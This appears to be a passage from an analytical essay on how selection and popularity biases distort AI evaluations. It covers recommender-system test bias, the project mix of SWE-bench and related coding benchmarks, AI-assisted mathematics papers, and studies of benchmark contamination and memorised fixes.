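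Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes (importance and simplicity) lead to the same effect (attention) and the analyst looks only at cases where that effect occurred. It is also called Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients. It is still a problem in medical research, where *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) examines how the different ways people come to be included in a set of health records can distort the apparent link between a disease and a possible cause.

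In an AI evaluation, the false pattern could be mistaken for a finding about the model. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems that are simple to state and 20% of the rest, whether or not they are important. Over all 100 problems, it solves 40% of both the important and the unimportant ones. Among the well-known problems, it still solves 40% of the important ones but 60% of the unimportant ones. A critic could conclude from those figures that AI succeeds mainly on problems that don't matter.

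The filter's effect depends on how importance and simplicity combine to make a problem famous. If importance doubled a problem's chance of becoming famous and simplicity tripled it, so that a problem with both traits had six times the chance, the traits would remain independent among the famous problems. Real attention probably lies somewhere between these cases. An analyst who has only the famous problems cannot tell how much of a pattern comes from the filter.

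### Popularity bias in recommender systems

Researchers who study recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films, songs or products, have analysed popularity bias in test data since at least 2010. They usually test a system by taking a record of people's ratings and hiding part of it. The system then suggests items to each person, and a suggestion counts as a hit if the person gave it a good rating in the hidden part. A suggestion that the person never rated counts as a miss, even if they would have loved it.

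Popular items have the most ratings in both the visible and hidden parts of the data, so a system can do well by suggesting the same bestsellers to everybody. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, explains that hiding the most recent ratings instead of random ones does not solve this, because items that were popular before the cut-off tend to stay popular after it. For the same reason, a software benchmark limited to recent bugs can still favour projects that were already prominent when the model was trained. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) simulated the effect of missing ratings and found cases in which the test ranked a bestseller list above a perfect personalised recommender.

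*Statistical biases in Information Retrieval metrics for recommender systems* (Bellogín, Castells and Cantador, 2017) separates two effects that correspond to level and ranking errors. Removing ratings at random from the hidden part of the data lowered the systems' measured precision but left their order much the same. Uneven popularity changed how the systems compared with each other.

To isolate the effect of popularity, Bellogín and colleagues generated ratings at random, so there were no tastes for a system to discover. Random suggestions had a precision of 0.0100. When every item had the same number of ratings, the bestseller list had a precision of 0.0077, slightly worse than random. As the ratings became more concentrated on a few items, the list's precision rose well above random, although the list still contained no information about what anyone liked.

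They then tried a fairer test on real film ratings. They divided the films into ten bands by popularity, scored each system within each band and averaged the results. The bestseller list fell to about the level of random suggestions. A method called pLSA, which had seemed only a little better than the bestseller list in the ordinary test, remained the best of the five, evidently because it used other information as well as popularity.

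Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, proved that whether rewarding popularity is a mistake depends on why people rate things. If someone's chance of rating a song depends only on whether they like it, the songs with the most good ratings are the best ones to suggest to everybody, and the ordinary test correctly favours them. If the chance depends on the song but not on whether the person likes it, as when marketing decides what people hear, the ordinary test still favours the songs with the most good ratings, but the best ones to suggest are those with the highest average rating. When both factors matter, any result is possible.

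To see which result occurs in practice, Cañamares and Castells recruited about 1,000 listeners and assigned each of them about 100 tracks at random from a pool of about 1,000. The listeners said whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers kept only the tracks that each listener already knew. On those data, ranking by the number of good ratings looked clearly better than ranking by average rating. On all the randomly assigned tracks, the order reversed, and the top suggestion from ranking by the number of good ratings was slightly worse than a random pick. Two personalised methods, one favouring popular tracks and the other favouring highly rated ones, also reversed order.

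A popularity filter can reverse a ranking in real data, and AI evaluators need some items chosen without regard to popularity to find out whether it has. They also should not assume that the bias always helps the same systems. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) found that measures based on correct suggestions reward popular items, while measures based on wrong suggestions penalise them.

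Other parts of this research do not transfer. A recommender can score points simply by naming something popular, but a coding agent has to fix the bug, so popularity can help it only indirectly, for example through what it learned about the project in training. Popularity can also be part of what makes a recommendation good, but not of what makes a bug fix correct. In *Item popularity and recommendation accuracy* (2011), Steck reports a user study in which people wanted at most a small shift towards less popular items.

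The available corrections also differ. Recommender datasets usually contain at least a few ratings of obscure items, and researchers can give those ratings extra weight. Steck proposed measures of this kind, and Yang, Cui and colleagues used weighting to cut the evaluation bias on a music dataset by more than 30% in *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation* (2018). A benchmark with a minimum star count has no items below the minimum to reweight.

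## Topics that popular items cover and leave out

To build the bug-fixing test *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from the 100 most downloaded packages in August 2023 on PyPI, the public library of Python software. They reasoned that widely used projects tend to have thorough documentation, clear rules for contributors and working code.

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects they used. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any candidate that failed to install or whose fix made no failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

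Most published scores now come from a 500-task subset, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable test. According to *RealSWE* (2026), OpenAI made the subset by having 93 professional developers review a random sample of 1,699 tasks and remove those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests. The table takes its counts from Jimenez and colleagues, its star counts from *TestGenEval* (2024), which does not list Requests, and the make-up of the 500 tasks from *SWE-ABS* (2026).

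| Project | Purpose | Stars | Pull requests collected | Tasks in SWE-bench | Tasks in Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 78,287 | 16,914 | 850 | 231 |
| SymPy | algebra | 12,657 | 11,928 | 386 | 75 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 6,264 | 4,931 | 187 | 44 |
| Matplotlib | charts | 19,756 | 16,545 | 184 | 34 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 59,057 | 15,159 | 229 | 32 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 4,325 | 9,469 | 95 | 22 |
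| xarray | labelled data | 3,523 | 3,416 | 110 | 22 |
| pytest | software testing | 11,719 | 5,147 | 119 | 19 |
| Pylint | code checking | 5,206 | 3,848 | 57 | 10 |
| Requests | web requests | – | 2,344 | 44 | 8 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 12,264 | 1,004 | 22 | 2 |
| Flask | websites | 67,203 | 2,434 | 11 | 1 |

These projects entered the test because they were popular, but the number of tasks each one supplies depended on the other selection rules. Flask has more than ten times as many stars as Sphinx, yet it supplies one of the 500 tasks, while Sphinx supplies 44. Django and Matplotlib started with almost the same number of pull requests, but 17% of Django's met the conditions about issues and tests, compared with 6% of Matplotlib's. More of Django's candidates then also passed the automatic checks.

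Django's share also rose, from 37% of SWE-bench to 46% of SWE-bench Verified. The rise is too large to be due to the random draw, so the reviewers must have rejected a smaller proportion of Django's tasks than of other projects' tasks. Django's issue reports may be clearer than most.

With shares this uneven, the number of projects overstates the variety. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the projects' shares of the tasks, then

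effective number of projects = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …).

The sum in brackets is the chance that two random draws from the test come from the same project. For Verified it is 26%, about the same as for a test with four projects of equal size. The full SWE-bench has an effective number of projects of about five.

### One project with more than half the tasks

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, gave agents the larger task of taking a project from one release to the next by following the release notes. They reused projects from SWE-bench and from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, so that existing agents could run the new test without changes. According to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), SWE-Gym accepts only projects with more than 500 stars, and nearly a third of its tasks come from one data-analysis library, pandas.

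SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, and 26 of them come from dvc, a tool for tracking data and machine-learning experiments. Eight come from Dask, four from Requests, three each from pydantic and Modin, and two each from Conan and scikit-learn. By the measure above, these seven projects provide about as much variety as three projects with equal numbers of tasks.

The imbalance probably has little to do with dvc's popularity. Le and colleagues kept only candidates whose starting point exactly matched a release, and projects with frequent releases have more of these candidates. They then checked a few hundred candidates by hand and kept the best.

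An agent that improves by 20 points on dvc tasks and not at all on others gains about 11 points on the whole test. Le and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that no single project drives the results. Their project-by-project figures can't show whether this is true, because they are inconsistent with the overall scores. With one of the two agent programs, the highest success rate for any project is 4.36%, yet the same eleven models solve about 9.7% of all tasks on average, which is impossible because an overall average can't exceed the highest project rate.

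### What the software tests leave out

Some of the gaps in SWE-bench Verified have causes other than popularity. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. About 87% are bug fixes and only 9% ask for new features. Brand and Denain attribute these gaps to the rule that each fix must come with a test, which favours small, isolated bugs, and to the human review, which removed loosely described tasks of the kind engineers often get at work.

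The most obvious omission is programming languages other than Python, the language of every SWE-bench task. Newer tests partly correct this. *Multi-SWE-bench* has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, although it also has a star minimum. According to *MemTrace* (2026), DeepSWE draws on 91 projects for its 113 tasks, of which 35 are in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. Neither test includes COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on.

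SWE-bench also covers little scientific software. *AInsteinBench* counts only one of its 12 projects, Astropy, as scientific, and Astropy supplies 22 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That count is rather strict, since many scientists use two of the other projects, SymPy and xarray, but none of the 12 simulates molecules or fluids.

All 12 are also libraries, meaning code that other programs use, rather than applications that people run. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* introduces two new tests to see how much such choices matter, including SWA-Bench, which has 535 tasks from 44 applications. With the same agent program, GPT-4o solved 16.6% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks but only 10.2% of the application tasks, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini solved about 8% of each. The applications came from lists of popular or previously studied projects,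 so this comparison mostly measures the effect of software type.

The other test, SWEE-Bench, is a more direct check on popularity. Its 885 tasks come from 366 Python libraries with a median of 365 stars, compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. Its fixes are longer, averaging 170 changed lines compared with 41, but its projects are much smaller. GPT-4o solved 15.1% of these tasks, which is close enough to its SWE-bench result that chance could explain the difference. Within each of the three tests, a project's star count had almost no correlation with GPT-4o's success (between −0.03 and 0.07). GPT-4o succeeded less often on tasks with longer fixes, and this correlation was much stronger (−0.28 to −0.40).

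This is evidence against a large level error from popularity alone, at least for the models of 2024. But SWEE-Bench started from the 8,000 most-downloaded Python packages, all with at least 100,000 downloads a month. It therefore leaves out less popular packages, and even its libraries with few stars could be in heavy use. Its automatic setup tool then installed only 514 of the 2,377 projects that had a suitable fix. That step probably removed projects with missing instructions or awkward installation, where an agent might struggle most.

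Automation has since made tests much broader. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) draws 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, and *SWE-Bench++* (2025) draws 11,133 tasks from 3,971 projects. *SWE-Bench++* also found that models did much better in some subject areas than in others, so the mix of topics can change a score even when a test covers many projects.

None of this includes private business code. Brand and Denain note that most software engineers work on code that outsiders cannot see, and no public list of it exists to sample from. Yang and colleagues used CRBugBench to measure a drop in performance on one company's private code. That is a reason to expect different results on private business code, but one company is too few to represent business software in general.

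### Choosing research papers and competitions

Tests of AI research ability rely more on expert judgement than on popularity counts. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its builders considered every paper that ICML, a leading conference, picked for an "Oral" or "Spotlight" presentation in 2024, then checked which were suitable. Their stated aim was a set of papers representative of current AI research.

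The range of topics is fairly wide for 20 papers, including language models, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, image generation and neural networks for physics equations. The rule excludes the large majority of accepted papers, which got only a poster, as well as papers that ICML rejected and papers that appeared elsewhere. As with Merton's forty-first chair, some of these must be about as good as the papers that got a talk.

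It is hard to guess which way this biases the score, because reviewers may favour clear papers, which are easier to reproduce, or ambitious ones, which are harder. To find out, somebody would have to run the same test on 20 papers drawn at random from the conference. That would take a lot of work, because each paper needs its own marking scheme. In PaperBench these schemes have between 94 and more than 2,500 entries.

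*MLE-bench* (2024), an OpenAI test of machine-learning engineering, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. It leaves out "community" competitions, which any user can set up, because Kaggle vets them less strictly. Its builders reviewed the remaining competitions by hand and kept only those that they judged relevant to modern engineering and whose marking they could reproduce.

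Before a Kaggle competition can become popular, someone has to decide the problem is worth a public contest, gather the data, and choose a single number to measure success. Engineers often spend much of their time on these steps. A test made of competitions therefore leaves out projects with no agreed goal or usable data, along with problems that nobody would sponsor.

### Open problems in mathematics

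Mathematics papers can show where people use AI outside benchmarks. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026, using an AI model to find authors' disclosures of AI use. In 1,712 papers, AI had helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing a proof or checking one formally. Those papers contained 717 records of named open problems. Their authors described 510 of these as fully resolved, 329 by proving the conjecture and 181 by disproving it. Jin and colleagues did not check the mathematics, so these are counts of reported solutions.

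Combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, had by far the most of these records, followed by number theory, algebraic geometry and probability. The same fields supply many of the papers in which AI helped with the mathematics. Jin and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including AI's strengths, differences in what communities disclose, and who the early users were, but conclude that their data cannot distinguish between them. The table, calculated from their counts, gives a rough comparison by separating papers in which AI helped with the mathematics from papers that used it only for other things, such as editing and coding.

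| Field | Papers | AI helped with the mathematics | AI used only for other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Differences in how readily people use AI and disclose it probably explain part of the concentration. If the fields differed only in these habits, both columns would rise and fall together, and to some extent they do. Specialists in combinatorics report more of both kinds of help than specialists in differential equations, and there is no obvious reason why AI would be better at editing a combinatorics paper.

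Numerical analysis doesn't fit that explanation. Numerical analysts report help with editing, coding and similar tasks nearly as often as combinatorialists do, but help with the mathematics only about a sixth as often. This suggests that current systems are better suited to the questions combinatorialists ask, many of which are short and self-contained. Another possibility is that numerical analysts have more use for coding help because they write a lot of code.

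Problem lists also seem to affect which topics get covered. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems that AI-assisted papers reported as resolved, and 14 are explicitly linked to Paul Erdős. He posed hundreds of problems, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom numbers them and tracks their status. Anyone trying an AI system on open problems can work through Bloom's list, while a specialist in another field may have to search old papers for suitable questions.

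However, the list of 50 also favors popular problems. A problem could appear only if it had a name and the paper gave the year it was posed, and more than half of the 717 records had no year. A question that a specialist raised at the end of an obscure paper is less likely to meet those conditions. The entries also aren't fully independent, since one paper accounts for three of the Erdős problems. Nagell proved the oldest entry, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, in the 1940s, so it is no longer open.

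The users are also concentrated in two countries. Authors in the United States and China each account for about a third of the papers in which AI helped with the mathematics, after adjusting for the number of authors per paper. We can't tell whether that is unusual without the same figures for mathematics papers in general. But the work is spread across many people, since 84% of the 2,764 authors appear on only one such paper.

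All three explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, researchers would need to test the same AI systems on a random sample of open questions from every field. Until then, a high score on famous named problems is evidence mainly about combinatorics and number theory, and a weak basis for predicting what AI can do with differential equations.

### Popular benchmarks and neglected occupations

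Benchmarks also gain users because they already have users. Researchers who want to compare a new coding agent with older ones choose a test on which the older ones already have scores. Builders of new tests save work by reusing old items, as many of the builders covered in Bean and colleagues' review did. SWE-EVO inherited projects this way, and *RealSWE* took all of its 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Any imbalance in an old test can pass into the new ones.

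This habit is older than language models. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that machine-learning researchers working on the same task were relying on fewer and fewer datasets, and that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use in the papers they studied. Those figures predate today's AI agents, so they don't measure the current field.

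*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) gives more recent examples from coding. OpenAI's document on GPT-5 reported results on only two coding benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench Verified. The announcement of the Qwen3-Coder model reported results on eight coding tasks, but five were of the same kind as SWE-bench. A reader could easily mistake those five results for independent signs of skill.

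Popular items leave out much more when the target population is paid work in general. Starting from a list of occupations is one way to see the gap. *GDPval* (2025), another OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, including nurses, lawyers and property managers as well as software developers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work.

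*GDPval* covers occupations chosen by total wages, and only those where people do most of the work on a computer. This replaces a popularity filter with an economic one, which also leaves gaps. Most of the more than 800 occupations in the US government's classification are missing, including nearly all manual work. But readers can see which ones are missing because the classification lists them all, whereas no complete list exists for bugs or open problems.

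### Whether a narrow test can predict broad ability

Builders of narrow tests can reasonably argue that a test of Python bugs can also rank models for other work, if models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. Employers make the same assumption when they treat a school mathematics grade as a sign of general ability.

Le and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified scores for 15 of the models they tested on SWE-EVO. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from their table, is about 0.79 with one agent program and 0.64 with the other. Someone who knew only the Verified scores could therefore guess the models' order on SWE-EVO, the harder test, fairly well, but would greatly overestimate their scores. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 72.8% of the tasks in Verified and at most 22.9% of those in SWE-EVO.

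Those correlations probably overstate how well Verified predicts performance on other kinds of work. Both tests use Python libraries, and two projects appear in both. The 15 models also range from GPT-4o, at 22% on Verified, to GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, at 73%, and almost any coding test would put models that far apart in the right order. Verified scores are less informative near the top. GLM-5 tied for first place on Verified but solved 37.5% of SWE-EVO with one agent program and 8.3% with the other. SWE-EVO is small enough that chance could account for some of this, as Le and colleagues warn.

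Developers can also weaken the correlation by training for the test. Shibaev and colleagues looked for this in one project, Django, because it makes up so much of SWE-bench Verified. They created three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function from its description, completing a half-written function, and repairing a deliberately broken function. They tested seven public models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style issues.

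That training mostly didn't help the models with other work on the same code, which it should have done if it had made them better programmers. The models showed limited gains or none on the Django tasks and on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. When Shibaev and colleagues trained models on one of their own three tasks, that didn't help with the other two either.

These models were small by current standards, and the experiment gave them no tools. The seven public models had learned to work with tools, so they might have done better in their usual setting. Companies training leading models also use a far wider range of material and usually report improvements on many tests, including some unrelated to code. Shibaev and colleagues accept that as stronger evidence of general progress. They object to papers that train a model for SWE-bench and conclude from a better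 score on it that the model has become better at coding.

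## Popular items and what models already know

A well-known test item can inflate a model's score even if nobody trained the model for that test. People copy popular projects and write tutorials, release notes and forum posts about them, and much of that text ends up in language models' training data. A popular web framework may appear in that data thousands of times before an evaluator asks the model to fix a bug in it, while a program with four users may not appear at all.

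The familiarity effect is the part of a model's score that comes from training on the test item or related material. It can make popular items look easier than the tasks they are meant to represent. In the bias formula, it is one reason the model might do better on items that are more likely to be selected.

A model can be familiar with a test item's subject, its project or the benchmark itself, and one item in SWE-bench Verified illustrates all three. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break, and the developers fixed this by changing how a text pattern matches the end of a name. A model might find the fix because it has learned how text patterns work in Python (the subject), because it knows that Django keeps its username rules in `validators.py` (the project), or because it has seen this item and its fix (the benchmark).

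Knowing about text patterns helps a model fix similar bugs anywhere, and knowing Django's layout helps it fix other Django bugs. Having seen the fix for a test item helps only with that item, so a success that relies on it is almost no evidence of how the model would do on other tasks. Models are usually familiar with a benchmark because of contamination, which means that test items, their solutions or close variants are in the training data.

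### Rare and popular facts

Researchers first studied familiarity using factual questions, where they could count how often the answer appeared in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

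To test whether the documents caused this, they trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell much more on questions that lost many documents than on those that lost few. The questions with the fewest relevant documents did not seem inherently harder, since people with background text did best on them.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and a far larger version of GPT-3 scored 19%.

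Recent models have stored many more rare facts than earlier ones but still have trouble retrieving them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could supply a fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, then asked four questions about the same fact without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro supplied 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it supplied, it reliably answered all four questions for 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering reduced that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

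The effect also varies between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about the most popular group of entities and 24% of those about the least popular group. Llama 4 Scout produced less than 10% in every group, with no clear trend. Differences like this can cause errors in how models are ranked.

These gaps may not carry over to software, because a coding agent can read the code of an unfamiliar project, whereas a model can't work out a poet's birthplace by reasoning.

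### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested how much models could do from memory. Ten models received only a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code, and had to say which file needed to change. An answer was correct if it matched any file in the developers' fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76%, with OpenAI's o3 highest.

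Models could give some of these answers without remembering the fix. About 27% of the issues mentioned the file, and a regular user of scikit-learn could guess that a bug in a linear model is in the folder for linear models. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other tasks and also reported results without the issues that mentioned the file. The table shows the values from their charts, averaged over the ten models.

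| Source of the tasks | All issues | Issues that do not give the file away |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues in SWE-bench projects | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular SWE-bench tasks and were also biased towards the 12 projects behind them. Their charts support the first conclusion better than the second. A bias towards the 12 projects should have raised accuracy on newer issues from those projects above accuracy on the outside projects, but the two averages were almost the same. (The text of the paper gives higher figures for the newer issues than its chart does, which makes the bias towards projects look stronger.)

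The models did clearly better on tasks that were in the benchmark, which suggests they had seen those tasks or their fixes before. The tasks' age could also explain some of the gap. Projects move and rename files, so a model trained mostly on older versions might identify the right file for an old issue but not for a new one. The experiment cannot show what happens with obscure projects, because the seven outside projects included NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

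Two further tests checked for memorised code. In the first, Liang and colleagues removed the functions each fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. In the second, models saw only the code just before each change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and the other seven models did so in 12% to 21%. The second test had no comparison group, and a model could sometimes guess a one-line change, so the first is better evidence of memorisation.

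### Disguising the project

Naming a file from memory is not the same as fixing a bug. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect on bug fixing itself by keeping the SWE-bench Verified tasks and disguising the projects. They made four changes, separately and together:

- They reworded the issue, leaving out incidental details but keeping everything that defined the task.
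- They renamed the project's files, functions and other parts. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back to the old ones.
- They changed the order of functions and classes within the files that the real fix had touched.
- They rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same way, bug included.

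For the last two changes, they ran each project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. Reviewers also compared 100 original and altered tasks for each type of change. The table gives the share of the 500 tasks that three models solved.

| Version of the tasks | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
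| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The top of their reported range of 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore describes that subset rather than the whole benchmark.

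New names caused most of the drop, with all of it for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 7.4 of 8.4 points for GPT 5.1 due to them. Rewording the issue made little or no difference, so the models did not depend on its exact wording.

With the disguise, the agents also took more actions per task, 62% more for GPT 5.1 and 116% more for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions went on finding and understanding the relevant code, rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task without the disguise, the agent searched for a familiar method name, found the right file almost at once and took 37 actions in total. With the disguise, it explored widely and took 217 actions to reach the same fix.

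This extra work doesn't prove that the models had memorised anything. Any programmer can guess roughly what the code does from the name `QuerySet`, but `LedgerSuite` is misleading, so the new names might slow down even a programmer who had never heard of Django.

#### The recall test

Chen and colleagues also tested directly for memorization. Human experts divided each issue into pieces of information and revealed them to the model a few at a time, starting with the broadest. The model also saw the task's identification number, but not the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained details they had not yet revealed.

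For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage by this standard. For more than 18%, the model reproduced part of the actual fix or its tests. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could do after training on the project without having seen the bug. The 18% figure is better evidence of familiarity with the benchmark, although some short fixes are easy to guess. Running the same procedure on tasks newer than the models would show how often the experts counted a good guess as leakage.

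#### The control on newer tasks

Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply made tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new GitHub issues. All 110 were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, the one model they tested. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions when the tasks were disguised.

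This control isolates the effect of familiarity with the benchmark, because the model could not have seen the new issues or their fixes in training. On these issues, the disguise did not lower the score. This suggests that the models did worse on the disguised SWE-bench Verified because they lost familiar cues, not because the misleading names or the translation program made bugs much harder to fix.

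The control cannot isolate familiarity with the project. A new bug can be in an old, famous project, so the model may still have known some of the code well. But the new tasks also come from a different mix of projects than those in SWE-bench Verified. If the model knew those projects less well, the disguise had less familiarity to remove, and we cannot tell from the unchanged score how much project familiarity matters. Chen and colleagues report that the extra work was greater in long-standing, widely used projects, so knowing a project probably at least saves effort. Familiarity with the subject remains in every version, because a disguised web framework still functions as a web framework.

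The control is also small. A score of 17.27% is 19 of 110 tasks. If the disguise had reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, about 24%, it would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could hide a difference of four or five.

A second experiment suggests that names matter even without a memorised fix. Chen and colleagues disguised three projects outside SWE-bench and asked the models questions about the code. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini's drop could be due to familiarity with those projects or to the ordinary usefulness of sensible names, but not to memories of SWE-bench fixes.

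Renaming doesn't always hide where code came from, either. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) test agents by having them build a whole project from a written specification. They took the first 11 of the 17 tasks from well-known projects that were very likely in the models' training data, and replaced the identifying names. They caution that a model may still recognise the project or recall its code. The best agent solved 15 of the 17 tasks, but this doesn't show how it would do on a design it had never seen.

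### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, usually tests that checked for something the issue did not mention. In one Pylint task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

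Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some were extremely difficult rather than impossible, so 84% is only a rough ceiling. But a model scoring near the top of the scale can gain points by knowing requirements the issue leaves out.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, Django's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added the setting around version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Those notes did not exist when developers were fixing the bug, so this kind of familiarity with a project is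 an advantage that a model would not have on a real task.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the username fix described earlier, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's identification number. These examples show that models from three companies had memorised fixes, but not how many points this added to each score.

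### Newer tests and other projects

If familiarity inflates scores on SWE-bench Verified, models should do worse on similar tasks they have not seen. They do, often by a wide margin, but the newer tests usually differ in other ways too.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* reports one of the largest gaps. With the same settings, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, which uses issues from 2024 and later. Popularity is unlikely to be the main reason, because every project in the newer test had over 1,000 stars. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that were also in SWE-bench, so its score fell by about 20 points even within those projects. It solved 18.89% of the remaining tasks, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

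The date of an issue doesn't explain much either, since the agent's success showed no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the older issues but few of the newest. This suggests that an issue isn't much easier just because it was online before a model's release. Benchmark items might still be easier, because people copy and discuss them far more than ordinary issues.

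Difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Fixes in SWE-bench-Live average 103 changed lines, more than twice the SWE-bench average. The agent solved 48% of the tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed more than 100 lines or at least three files. Reviewers had also removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified. Even the 216 tasks from projects that appear in both benchmarks aren't a close match, because none come from Django, which supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified, and 142 come from Matplotlib and Pylint.

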